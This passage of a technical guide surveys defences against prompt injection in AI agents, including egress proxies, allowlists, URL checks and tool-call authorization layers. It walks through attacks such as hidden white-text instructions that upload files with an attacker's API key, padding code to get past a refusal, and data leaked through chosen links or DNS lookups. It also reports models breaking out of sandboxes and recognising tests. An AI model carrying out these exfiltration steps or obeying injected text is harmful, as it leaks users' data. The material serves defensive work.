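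The hardened prompt listed the permitted addresses and instructed the model to refuse any others. It stopped all four direct attacks on every model. It also stopped the planted review on GPT-oss, but that attack succeeded against Llama in all ten trials, up from six without the hardening. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the hardening amplified the attack on Llama. That is doubtful, because in the hardened test they added a false announcement to the review that the list now included the internal address, so the two columns compare different attacks. But the result does show that a list that exists only in the prompt is weak, since other text in the prompt can claim to change it.

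The counts are rough, partly because each set of ten trials took place in one conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers. Claude's refusals to probe a port, for instance, shrank from long explanations to almost single words. Except in the blind attack, a trial counted as a success only if the assistant repeated what it had received, so the table leaves out requests that the assistant made without reporting the result. The tests date from April 2026, and the researchers did not tune their attacks to the newer models. The zeros for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are good evidence that these models resist simple attempts, but little evidence that they would resist a determined attacker.

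### Data that leaves without a trace in the answer

Lan and colleagues tested attacks that send data out. They ran an agent on their own machines with Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and placed secrets such as an API key in its context. The user always asked the agent to summarise a web page. The page contained an instruction, disguised as a system requirement, to make a web request that included the secret. A separate server recorded what arrived, so the measurement did not depend on what the agent reported.

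The researchers put the instruction in the page's title, description, body or link text. The agent reached the page directly or through redirects, which are responses that send a visitor to another address. The instruction was either to make one request or to carry out a longer series of steps. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations (4 × 2 × 2) 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

Data reached the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%). The model almost always complied when the page asked for one request (238 of 240 runs). It made more mistakes with the longer instructions, and data reached the server in 185 of those 240 runs. Redirects made almost no difference.

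In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked harmless. The user asked for a summary and got one, but the agent had already sent the secret out through a tool call. A company that checks its agent by reviewing the answers would have missed about 400 of the 423 leaks.

In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server, since those pages gave it no reason to. This confirms that the server was recording attacks rather than stray requests.

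Lan and colleagues then compared defences by running each one 30 times against the simplest attack, in which text in the body of the page prompts the agent to make a single request.

| Defence | Share of runs in which data left |
|---|---|
| None | 1.000 |
| Hardened system prompt | 0.667 |
| Delimiters around the page | 1.000 |
| Hardened prompt and delimiters | 0.567 |
| Domain allowlist | 0 |

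The hardened prompt told the model that web content is data and that it must never follow instructions found there. The delimiters were tags around the page, with a note that anything between them was untrusted. They had no effect by themselves. Adding them to the hardened prompt reduced the number of runs that leaked from 20 to 17, a difference that could easily be chance.

With the allowlist, the model still attempted the request in every run, and ordinary code refused it each time. The setup almost guaranteed this result, since the list contained four domains, the attacker's was plainly not one of them, and any working allowlist would have blocked it. Lan and colleagues acknowledge the harder problem of an attacker who can use a domain on the list, but they did not test it.

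The paper also tests filters that look for suspicious destinations or for text resembling a secret, and no data left in those runs either. Some of these results are hard to interpret. With one filter active, the model made no attempt to send data out, and the paper suggests that the model avoids such requests under monitoring. But the filter worked outside the model, which had no obvious way to detect it, so something else about those runs may have differed.

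The 88.1% figure comes from one seven-billion-parameter model with a minimal system prompt and the secrets in plain view, so it is not an estimate for agents in general. Lan and colleagues describe this setup as favourable to the attacker, but they also call their success rates a lower bound because the attack texts were simple. They suspect that larger models could be more vulnerable because such models follow instructions more reliably. In TicketOracle, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attempt, including the planted review, which gives some reason to doubt this. But Llama 3.3, which is ten times the size of Lan and colleagues' model, complied with most attempts, so size alone does not protect a model.

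### Checks that shipped with holes

A check in code does not depend on the model's judgement, but developers often get URL checks wrong. LangChain's JavaScript library includes a crawler, `RecursiveUrlLoader`, which follows links from a starting page and is meant to stay on the same site by default. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26019* (11 February 2026) describes two faults in it. The crawler compared addresses as plain text, so some addresses on other sites could pass as part of the starting site. It also did not check for private addresses or the metadata service. Anyone who could put a link on a page the crawler visited could therefore direct it to an internal service.

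LangChain fixed both faults, but two weeks later OSV's *GHSA-mphv-75cg-56wg* (2026) reported that the new check covered only the first address. If that address redirected the crawler, it followed the redirect without checking again, even to an internal service. The next fix made the crawler check every redirect as well.

Both flaws have a severity score of 4.1 out of 10, but according to the second advisory, its flaw may expose cloud credentials, and most cloud deployments give the crawler the necessary network access. A general score can't reflect what those credentials allow, so a company has to judge the severity from the role it attached to the machine.

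Grafana (2026) describes a flaw in its MCP server, rated 8.6 for severity, as a confused deputy. Without logging in or fooling a model, a remote attacker could choose where the server sent its requests and so obtain the server's own access token.

Two August 2026 entries from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, show how basic the mistakes can be. *CVE-2026-81093* (2026) reports that one MCP tool checked only that the text was a well-formed web address, so internal addresses passed. *CVE-2026-80347* (2026) reports that another server, `mcp-fetch`, checked for private addresses but skipped the check when an address was in one of the standard notations.

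MCP's reference fetch server now blocks loopback, private and link-local addresses by default and checks every redirect. According to its README, a gap remains because the server looks up a domain name's address before sending the request, and the name may lead to a different address by the time the server connects. Syed recommends checking the address at the moment of connection and also restricting the server's network access from outside its own code. Even a flawless check for internal addresses would not stop the kind of leak that Lan and colleagues measured, because an attacker's server can have a public address.

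## Restricting where an agent can connect

To keep an agent from sending data to an attacker's public server, an operator has to limit which public addresses the agent can reach, not just block internal ones. This limit, called an egress control, also stops an attacker from opening a remote shell (a live command line on the agent's machine). NVIDIA warns that with open network access, an attacker can do this through a hijacked agent without exploiting any other flaw.

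### Building a single exit

The operator first blocks all outbound traffic from the agent's sandbox, then opens one route out through a proxy, a program that checks each request and makes the connection on the agent's behalf. The operator then allows destinations one at a time, as the task turns out to require them.

OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021), the entry on server-side request forgery in a standard list of web security risks, recommends blocking network traffic by default and allowing only listed exceptions. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to the network. An operator who instead allows all traffic except to known bad addresses can never complete the blocklist, because an attacker can register a new domain in minutes.

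Denying traffic by default also protects other people's systems from the agent. In summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their models had reached other organisations' real systems during security tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

The block has to include name lookups. Before a program connects to a website, it asks a DNS server for the numeric address behind the name. If a hijacked agent looks up `my-secret-key.attacker.example`, the DNS server can forward the query to the attacker's own name server, which gives the attacker the key even if the agent never connects to a website. NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to trusted DNS servers. But a trusted server may still forward the query, so it is safer to block all lookups from the sandbox and have the proxy resolve names only after finding them on the list.

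The proxy and its list must be outside the agent's process, where the agent can't change them. Most programs use a proxy only when configured to, and a script the agent writes can ignore that configuration and connect directly. The direct connection fails if the sandbox's only route out is through the proxy. The proxy also catches requests that nobody knew about, such as the image downloads in LangChain's token counter.

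NVIDIA's rule of asking the user each time also applies to destinations that are not on the list. An agent that runs unattended has no user to ask, so its proxy should refuse those connections.

### Checking one request

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* covers a narrow case of server-side request forgery. When an MCP client logs in to a server, it fetches several addresses that the server supplies, and a malicious server can supply internal ones. The recommended checks suit any tool that fetches URLs. Combined with OWASP's advice, they give roughly this sequence:

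1. Parse the URL once, with a standard library, and use the result for both the check and the connection. In `https://carrier.example@evil.example/`, everything between the slashes and the `@` is a user name. A check that only looks for the carrier's name in the text would approve a request that goes to `evil.example`.
2. Require HTTPS, the expected port, and a host name that exactly matches an entry on the list. This rules out URLs that open local files, and services on other ports, such as a database on the same machine.
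3. Resolve the name, and refuse the request if any resulting address is private, loopback or link-local. This protects internal services and the cloud metadata service when a harmless-looking name leads to them.
4. Connect to the numeric address that passed the check, without looking the name up again. Otherwise an attacker can return a safe address for the check and an internal one a moment later, a trick called DNS rebinding.
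5. Refuse redirects, or treat each one as a new request and start again from the beginning. This stops an approved page from forwarding the agent to a forbidden one.
6. Permit only the methods and headers the task needs. A tool limited to GET requests can't obtain a session token from AWS's newer metadata service, and one that sends no cookies or keys can't act in anybody's account by means of them.
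7. Limit the size of the response and the time it may take, so that a huge or endless page can't exhaust the machine or fill the model's prompt.

The third step is easy to get wrong. The Model Context Protocol guidance warns developers not to write their own code for recognising internal addresses, because attackers use unusual notations that such code often misses. For example, `127.0.0.1` can be written as `2130706433` or `0x7f000001`. The guidance suggests using an existing egress proxy that refuses internal destinations, such as Stripe's Smokescreen.

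An ordinary proxy can't carry out all seven steps, because HTTPS encrypts most of the request. It can read the host name but passes the rest along unread. To check the path, method or headers, it has to decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, which works only if the operator installs the proxy's certificate in the sandbox. This takes extra work and exposes every secret in the traffic to the proxy. But a proxy that checks only host names can't prevent attacks like the one on Claude Cowork.

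### How files left through an approved domain

Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, runs code in a virtual machine whose proxy allows connections only to a short list of domains. The list included `api.anthropic.com` because the product needs that API to work. The API also stores files, and each upload goes to the account whose API key is sent with the request.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had found the weakness in October 2025, before Cowork existed, while testing the feature that runs code for Claude's chat service. The feature's default network setting, "Package managers only", also allowed connections to Anthropic's API. *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how he put instructions and his own API key in a document. When the target user asked Claude to analyse the document, Claude saved the user's last conversation to a file and uploaded it to Rehberger's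 account. Claude often refused when it noticed the key, until he padded the code with harmless lines, such as one printing "Hello, world". Anthropic closed his report within an hour as out of scope, but acknowledged five days later that closing it was a mistake.

Cowork came out in January 2026 with the same weakness, and two days later a security firm published an attack on it. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the victim gives Cowork a folder of confidential property files and uploads a Word document disguised as a skill for analysing them. Instructions hidden in the document in white, one-point type make Claude run a command that uploads the largest file it can find, using the attacker's key. Cowork never asks for approval, and the attacker gets a loan estimate containing partial Social Security numbers. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but the stronger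 Opus 4.5 also uploaded customer records in a separate test.

The proxy correctly found the destination on the allowlist. But by allowing its API, Anthropic had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. The company concluded that an allowlist is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a destination filter, because it allows every function reachable at the listed domains.

Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests carrying that machine's own session token. The proxy therefore rejects requests that use an attacker's key, even though they go to an address Anthropic trusts. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch other addresses. Rehberger had proposed much the same restriction in October, suggesting that the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

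Anthropic couldn't put this check on its own servers because a request from Cowork looks the same there as a request from any other program. A proxy inside the virtual machine is closer to the agent, though, so it presumably works only as long as the agent's code can't gain administrator rights on that machine.

### Choosing what goes on the list

The Cowork fix depends on each session having one legitimate token. Many useful domains are harder to restrict because strangers can collect data there without an account key that a proxy could check. Willison describes several cases in which attackers or researchers got data out through approved domains:

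- The email assistant in Superhuman could load images from `docs.google.com`. Google Forms is on the same domain and stores data it receives in a GET request, so an injected email could send the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker's form.
- Google's coding tool Antigravity came with a list of permitted sites for its browser. The list included `webhook.site`, where anyone can set up a page that logs incoming requests.
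- Salesforce's agent software still permitted images from a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered the domain and received data about sales leads.

Before adding a domain to the allowlist, an operator should find out who else can read what the agent sends there. If anyone can open an account or create a form on the domain, the entry needs a narrower rule, such as one that allows only a single path and HTTP method. An agent that installs software packages may need to download from a registry but rarely needs to publish to it. Operators should also review existing entries, because a domain can change owner and a service can add an upload function without telling its users.

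Even a well-chosen list doesn't control what comes back, since a permitted site can host a malicious package or a comment with injected instructions.

### Agents that must browse the open web

A short list of allowed sites is no use to an agent that compares prices or researches a medical question. OpenAI argues against even a long list of reputable sites, partly because strict rules produce frequent warnings and people learn to click through the warnings. Developers can restrict browsing by several other methods, and each makes the agent less useful in a different way.

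One way to restrict where an agent can connect is to prevent it from writing its own URLs. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a tool that fetches a URL only if it already appears in the conversation, for example in the user's message or a search result. If Claude follows an injected instruction to append a secret to a URL, the fetch fails because the resulting URL was not already in the conversation. The tool also rejects URLs longer than 250 characters, which limits how much data one request can carry, although an API key would fit easily.

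The tool originally also accepted links on pages it had already fetched. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) explains how Ayush Paul exploited this in Claude's chat service. Paul built a website with instructions for Claude to find the user's profile by following links letter by letter, so the sequence of links Claude chose spelled out the answer. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had fetched. The fix also prevents much of what people mean by browsing. The agent can open a search result but can't click through to the next page, and it can't fill in a search form by writing the query into the URL.

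The rule is also weaker when an application puts strangers' text into the user's message. If the shop's software passes a support ticket to the model that way, any link in the ticket counts as user-supplied. A newer setting described by Anthropic excludes links that appear only in the results of the developer's own tools, so it would help only if the ticket arrived as a tool result.

OpenAI's rule for ChatGPT is less strict, since it lets the agent automatically load any URL that OpenAI's crawler has found on the public web, but no others. The choice of URL can still carry information. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that an attacker whose website has 36 indexed pages can assign one to each letter and digit. Choosing one of N pages reveals log₂ N bits, so each request reveals about 5 bits with 36 pages and 12 bits with 4,096.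 Rehberger suggests preventing the agent from fetching the same URL twice in a session. With 36 pages, the name "anna" would then arrive as "an". An attacker with thousands of indexed pages could get around this restriction more easily.

The public-index rule interrupts users when a link is not in the index. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*, some websites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, and ChatGPT then asks the user to confirm every link to those sites. One of OpenAI's examples is a car-search link that reveals that the user lives in London. The user probably wants that search, but a hijacked agent could send the same fact to somebody else. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes showing the user what the agent is about to transmit, or blocking the transmission and telling the agent to find another way. Users can judge a confirmation request more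 easily when they see the data itself than when they see only a web address.

An operator can also have a separate component read the web and pass back only what the agent needs. Anthropic notes that a sub-agent can return structured facts instead of raw text, but warns that this opens a new route for injections if the main agent trusts the sub-agent's output more than other tool results. Restricting the form of the sub-agent's output makes this safer.

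Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, built such a restriction for browser agents. Their software replaces the parts of a page that the site's owner can't vouch for, such as reviews and comments, with labelled placeholders. The agent can ask a second, isolated model about a hidden part. That model reads the text but can answer only with a yes or no, a number, a date or an item from a fixed list. The agent therefore can't see a comment telling it to log in again at `evil.com`.

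The researchers tested this on 100 tasks across ten websites they had built. Three agents completed about as many tasks as they did without the protection, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. In a separate test, none of the attacks succeeded, mostly because the design keeps the agent from ever seeing the attacker's words.

The agent mainly loses the ability to do tasks that need free text. On GitLab, it couldn't find out which feature an issue requested, because the answer is a sentence. Nikolić and colleagues made such tasks possible again by asking the user to approve the text first, which brings back approval prompts and their problems. An attacker can still cause a wrong answer of the permitted type, which could, for example, make the agent select the wrong repository.

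The guarantee also requires an honest site owner and a correct label on every untrusted part of the page. Few sites supply such labels today. When a model inferred the labels from the page's structure, with the text removed, it missed roughly 7% of the kinds of untrusted element on Booking.com, 10% on GitLab and none on Reddit. An attacker's text could reach the agent through any element the model missed.

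The most thorough protection against theft is to give the browsing agent no private data. Anthropic's documentation for its fetch tool recommends using it only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data, even though the tool can't fetch addresses that Claude makes up. An agent without email, files, memories or logins has little to disclose, even if it follows every link an attacker offers. However, the user has to copy any relevant details into the request and carry the results back, and the agent can't do tasks such as checking a bank balance or booking with a saved card. It still needs the checks on internal addresses, because its machine may be able to reach systems that hold private data.

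For research on public topics, this separation is worth the inconvenience. It is much less attractive for a personal assistant, whose purpose is to combine private information with the web. The assistant's operator will probably have to accept some leakage and avoid giving the agent access to the most sensitive accounts.

### One destination for the support agent

The shop's support agent doesn't need to browse. To decide whether an order is lost, it needs only the parcel carrier's tracking page, so the shop can replace `web_fetch` with a tool called `track_parcel`. The new tool takes no URL. Ordinary code outside the sandbox reads the parcel number from the order, builds the address and sends the request through the proxy, which decrypts it to check it. The shop's rule might look like this:

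| Part of the request | Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel number | taken from the order by code | the model putting customer data in the address |
| Host | exactly `track.carrier.example`, over HTTPS | requests to an attacker's server |
| Numeric address | public, checked before connecting | a changed DNS record leading to the shop's internal systems |
| Path | the status page only | use of the carrier's other functions, such as redirecting a delivery |
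| Method and headers | GET, without cookies or keys | acting in the shop's account with the carrier |
| Redirects | refused | the carrier's site forwarding the request elsewhere |
| Response | at most 100 KB, reduced to a date and one of five delivery statuses | instructions hidden in a delivery note reaching the model |

The rule for the path applies the lesson from Cowork, since a carrier may well let people change a delivery address on the same domain as its tracking page. If the carrier moves that page, the tool stops working and an employee has to update the rule.

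The shop's software also has to reach the model provider and the payment service. Those connections should start from the runtime, outside the sandbox that runs any code the agent writes. The proxy should accept only the shop's own keys for these connections. Otherwise the provider's API could become a way to send data out, as Anthropic's did.

Restricting the response also hides information the agent could use. A driver's note such as "left with the neighbour at number 12" would resolve many complaints about missing parcels, but the agent sees only the status "delivered", so an employee has to open the tracking page and read the note.

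## Checking each tool call outside the model

A network rule can keep the support agent away from an attacker's server, but it can't easily distinguish an $80 refund from an $8,000 one. For that, the shop has to examine the tool call and its arguments. The easiest way is to leave this check to the model and instruct it to stay within its job.

### How well models police themselves

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested that approach on 200 tasks designed to tempt a model into using a tool outside its role. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer messages an analytics agent and tells it to override the access controls and refund $5,000. Each model was shown 71 to 182 tools, some from its own field and some from a forbidden one.

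| Model | No guidance | Prompt listing the permitted tools | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool. The proxy stood between the model and the MCP tools. The zeros were certain in advance because the proxy showed the model only the tools for its role and checked the role again when a call arrived.

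The models behind the first column's figures hadn't been told which tools were off limits, so those figures don't measure disobedience. The second column's figures may overstate it, because Uppala required a tool call in every task. A model couldn't refuse and could comply only by picking a permitted tool that didn't fit. In a separate test, Uppala dropped that requirement and gave the models 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the list in the prompt, Haiku refrained from calling a tool on 99 requests and Llama on only 13, although Llama had been the most obedient model when a call was required.

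These are also small models, and larger ones resist attacks better. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, and in 5–6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts. Mellafe Zuvic likewise found that flagship models resisted better than cheaper ones.

The wording of an injection also affects how often a model attempts an unauthorized call. Mellafe Zuvic compared crude injections with ones that presented the same action as a necessary part of the user's task. Mistral Large attempted the call in 2.7% of the crude cases and 45.9% of the disguised ones, and GLM-4.7's rate rose from 28.3% to 100%. A low rate against one style of attack is therefore weak evidence of a low rate against another.

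Models have also become less likely to overstep when nobody is attacking them. Pogorelec (2026) reports less sandbox-breaking by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Recent Claude models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but once there, they misbehaved far less often than earlier models. Simple deployment measures reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%.

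Some of this improvement may come from models recognising a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43% of Anthropic's automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 contained internal signs that the model took the situation for a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

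Even a 0.1% success rate for attacks is too high when each attempt costs the attacker almost nothing. If 10,000 hostile pages each have a 0.1% chance of hijacking an agent, about ten will succeed. A model that resists hijacking reduces the number of bad calls that an outside check has to catch, but a company that moves money through an agent still needs the check.

### Where the check belongs

Security engineers divide a tool-call check into two parts. The decision point is code that takes the proposed call, the policy and some trusted facts about the session, and returns "allow" or "deny". The enforcement point is on the path to the tool and runs the tool only if the decision point returns "allow". In LangGraph, a developer could use the `wrap_tool_call` hook as the enforcement point and have it call a separate function for the decision.

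Surapani and colleagues argue that the decision has to combine the chain of authority (who delegated what to whom) with provenance (where the content behind the proposed action came from). For a refund, the decision point has to take into account which customer the agent is serving and whether the amount came from the order database or the text of the ticket.

The enforcement point protects only the calls that pass through it. Mellafe Zuvic describes three places to put it: inside the application, in a separate program on the same machine, and in a central gateway. Putting it inside the application is easiest, but if the agent can run its own code in the same process, that code may be able to read the payment key and contact the payment service directly.

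Millstone, Akidau and colleagues avoid this in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) by keeping the service's credential behind the enforcement point, where the agent can't use it. They also warn that hiding a tool from the model is not enough if the tool still accepts calls. Uppala's proxy makes its second check for the same reason, since a hijacked model may name a tool that wasn't on its list.

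Uppala's proxy allows or blocks each call based only on the agent's role and the tool, so it would let a payments agent refund any amount to anyone. The shop needs a decision point that also checks the call's arguments, such as the refund amount and recipient.

### A refund and a payout change, step by step

ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's authorization layer, checks a call in five stages and stops at the first failure. The table shows these stages for the shop's $80 refund and for the payout change from Mellafe Zuvic's test.

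| Stage | Rule | $80 refund | Payout change to `acct_ATTACKER_999` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known tool | the policy lists the tool | passes | passes |
| Allowed values | each restricted argument is on its list | passes, because the order belongs to this ticket | fails, because the list contains only `acct_MERCHANT_001` |
| Money ceiling | the amount is a finite number from zero to the limit | passes, with a limit of $80 | not reached |
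| Repeat protection | the runtime has supplied an operation key | passes | not reached |
| Refusal by default | ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a stage or causes an error | the refund goes through | the tool never runs |

The support agent has no reason to change payout accounts, so the shop would leave that tool out of the agent's policy, and ScopeGate would refuse the call at the first stage. The allowed-values stage matters for an agent that manages the shop's finances and needs the tool.

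For the refund, the list of allowed orders and the $80 limit have to come from the customer's login and the order database. Ordinary code can load them when the ticket opens and leave them unchanged until it closes.

Protection against repeated calls depends on how the developer sets up the operation key. This key, usually called an idempotency key, lets a payment service recognise a second request for the same operation and ignore it. ScopeGate checks only that a key is present. If the runtime builds the key from the order number, a second refund for the same order carries the same key and the payment service can reject it. If the runtime generates a new key for every call, a hijacked agent could refund the order twice.

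Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 calls designed to get past it, and the current version rejected all of them. Some calls changed the capitalization of an account name, added invisible characters or replaced a letter with a lookalike from another alphabet. Others used the wrong data type, misspelled a tool's name or left out the operation key.

The money check in an earlier version let through a refund of NaN dollars. NaN, "not a number", is a special value that computers use for the result of an undefined calculation, and every greater-than comparison with it is false. The check refused an amount only if it was greater than the ceiling, so it did not refuse NaN. The corrected version refuses every amount that isn't shown to be acceptable, which applies Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults to a single line of code.

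In another test, a GLM-5.2 model played the attacker for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorized attempts, and ScopeGate refused them all. The other rounds produced nine malformed calls and two legitimate ones, and ScopeGate allowed the legitimate ones. In a replica of a payment agent, two cheaper models each attempted the attacker's payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate refused every attempt.

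Mellafe Zuvic, who built ScopeGate, also produced these results and limits the claim to the attacks and number of rounds tested. There is less evidence about ordinary work. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls by the two cheaper models, but ten calls are far too few to show how often it would block legitimate calls in a real business.

### Who writes the rules

A shop with one payout account can write its list in a minute, but an assistant that handles hundreds of kinds of request needs many more rules.

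*Progent* (2025) describes a system that checks an agent's tool calls against rules that allow or forbid them. A rule can depend on the call's arguments and specify what happens after a refusal, so the shop could allow `issue_refund` up to $80 for the ticket's order and send larger requests to an employee. Operators can write the rules by hand or have a language model write them for each request and update them as results come in.

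Handwritten rules are easy to inspect but also easy to get wrong, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns in its discussion of Progent. Progent's tools check rules for type errors and overlapping conditions, but they can't verify that a rule matches what the operator wanted.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the rule from the user's request instead. It argues that a general limit doesn't express what a user has authorized. If company policy caps payments at $500 and a user asks the agent to pay $100, the agent has no permission to pay $499.

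Their system, PAuth, handles a request such as "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account" in four steps:

1. Chase uses a language model to translate the request, once, into a formula for the call it should expect: a transfer to Citi of the user's Citi balance divided by four.
2. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 with a digital signature that identifies where the number came from.
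3. The agent asks Chase to pay Citi $100 and passes on the signed balance.
4. Chase verifies the signature, works out the formula and accepts the payment. For $101, or for any other recipient, it would ask the user.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 ordinary tasks and 634 hostile calls, which changed an argument, substituted a tool or skipped a condition. PAuth accepted all the tasks and blocked all the hostile calls. Forty-four of the tasks needed at least three tool calls, and the user didn't have to approve each call. But the researchers assume that the request is unambiguous, that the user reviews it carefully and that the service's model translates it correctly. PAuth asks the user about any call that doesn't match the formula, so a mistranslation should usually lead to an unnecessary question rather than a wrong payment. Each service would also have to adopt the system and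 receive the user's request.

PAuth suits a personal assistant better than the shop's support agent. It treats the request as the source of authority, which makes sense when the account holder is asking. But a support ticket comes from a customer who wants the shop's money, and a request for $800 doesn't authorize the shop's agent to pay it, so the shop has to set the rule for what its agent may pay.

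*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) presents a third arrangement, in which the operator writes a general policy and a policy engine grants access one call at a time. The agent proposes a call and declares a purpose, such as paying a bill. If the call meets the policy's conditions, the engine issues a capability, which is a signed token for one action on one resource. In the banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers a single call. To get it, the agent must already have permission to check the balance, and the recipient must appear in the user's request or another trusted source. The engine therefore refuses a transfer to an account number that appears only in an injected transaction record.

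A hijacked model can declare any purpose the policy accepts, so the declaration alone offers little protection. The engine also keeps a trust score for each agent. By default, the score starts at 0.8, loses 30% after each refused or abnormal call, and regains 1% of its distance from 1 after each normal one. An agent needs a score of at least 0.8 to send money. One refusal lowers the score to 0.56, and by these rules the agent then needs 79 normal calls before it can send money again. This hampers an attacker who is probing for gaps, but an attacker could also block legitimate payments by provoking a refusal.

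Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks and 949 attacks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office software. These are the results with GPT-4o:

| Control | Ordinary tasks completed | User tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 81% | 73.6% | 45.6% |
| Progent, with rules by GPT-4o | 68.0% | 59.6% | about the same as AgentCap |
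| AgentCap, with rules by the researchers | 78.4% | 74.9% | 5.1% |

With the newer GPT-5.4, AgentCap reduced successful attacks from 33.2% to zero, and the agent completed 7.2 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks.

The comparison gave AgentCap an advantage because the researchers wrote its rules after reading the benchmark's tools and task descriptions, whereas GPT-4o wrote Progent's rules at run time. The ten-point gap on ordinary tasks may therefore be due as much to the difference between careful human rules and quick machine-written ones as to any difference between the systems. Each result also comes from a single run, in which attackers did not adapt to the defence.

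The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o show where such policies fail. Some only tried to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls doesn't cover. Others used an argument that the policy left unrestricted, or arrived through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

### Rules an attacker can't edit

Suppose the shop let its model maintain the list of payout accounts. An attacker would write that the shop has changed banks and that `acct_ATTACKER_999` is now its verified account. The model would add the account to the list and then propose the payout change, and the check would approve it.

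Progent's automatic updates carry this risk because a model decides after a tool call whether to change the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* notes that the update may loosen the rules if the tool's result contains an injection.

Mellafe Zuvic's ban on model-written policy would also exclude PAuth, but PAuth's model translates only the user's request, before the agent reads anything from outside. CapScope, which predicts which files a coding task needs, takes a similar approach. The danger comes from text that an attacker can influence, so banning models that read only trusted text seems stricter than necessary, even though they can still make mistakes on their own.

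Fixed rules make an agent less flexible. If the shop really changes banks, an employee has to edit the list through a system the agent can't use, and payout changes fail until then. Rules derived in advance also block steps nobody foresaw. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao attribute much of Progent's lower completion rate to rules that permitted only the argument values the model had anticipated.

Millstone and colleagues offer a partial solution that splits the policy in two. The data owner sets the maximum access, and each agent's developer can only narrow it. A company could treat model-written rules the same way, letting the model tighten the limits for each task. A successful injection might then block useful work, but it could never give the agent more access than the owner allowed.

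### What a check on one call misses

A hijacked agent can do harm through calls that are each acceptable on their own. If the shop's agent may change a delivery address and send a replacement for a lost parcel, an attacker who gets it to do both receives somebody else's goods.

AgentCap lets an operator forbid certain permissions from being active together in one session, or require one step before another. It can also search the policy for bad combinations before deployment. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, the search covered all 28 pairs and found that the agent could never delete a customer, because one rule required a permission that another rule excluded. Rules like these can block legitimate requests, since a customer who has moved house may need both a new address and a replacement. A rule against holding two permissions at once may also miss an attacker who waits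 for one to expire before requesting the other.

Totals are harder to control than individual calls. ScopeGate's ceiling applies to each call, so 200 refunds of $80 on 200 different orders would all pass and cost $16,000. AgentCap's budget limits how many calls one token covers, but issuing another token doesn't depend on the total money spent so far. Surapani and colleagues describe limiting aggregate effects as one of the two main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

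The shop could set a limit of $2,000 in refunds per day, but the decision point would then need a reliable record of earlier refunds. Suppose agents have already refunded $1,900, and two agents each propose an $80 refund at the same moment. If the decision point checks both requests before either refund goes through, it approves both, because each would bring the total to only $1,980. The shop then refunds $2,060. To prevent this, the system has to check the limit and reserve the money in one indivisible step before it calls the payment service, and release the money if the payment fails.

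The shop also has to decide whether to limit total refunds per agent, per customer or across the whole shop. An attacker can get around a per-agent limit by spreading refunds over ten agents, or a per-customer limit by controlling ten accounts. A shop-wide limit covers both cases, but one attacker could use it up and block everyone else's refunds until an employee steps in. The best option is probably a low limit per customer and a higher one for the shop, with an employee reviewing anything above either.

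Millstone and colleagues say that rules about time and totals need a trustworthy, ordered history of events. They did not evaluate such rules, but their tests show how an agent can accumulate information. The researchers, who work for the data company Redpanda, built a boundary that checks the call and edits the response, removing records, fields or sensitive values before the model sees them. They tested it with four models on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work and support requests.

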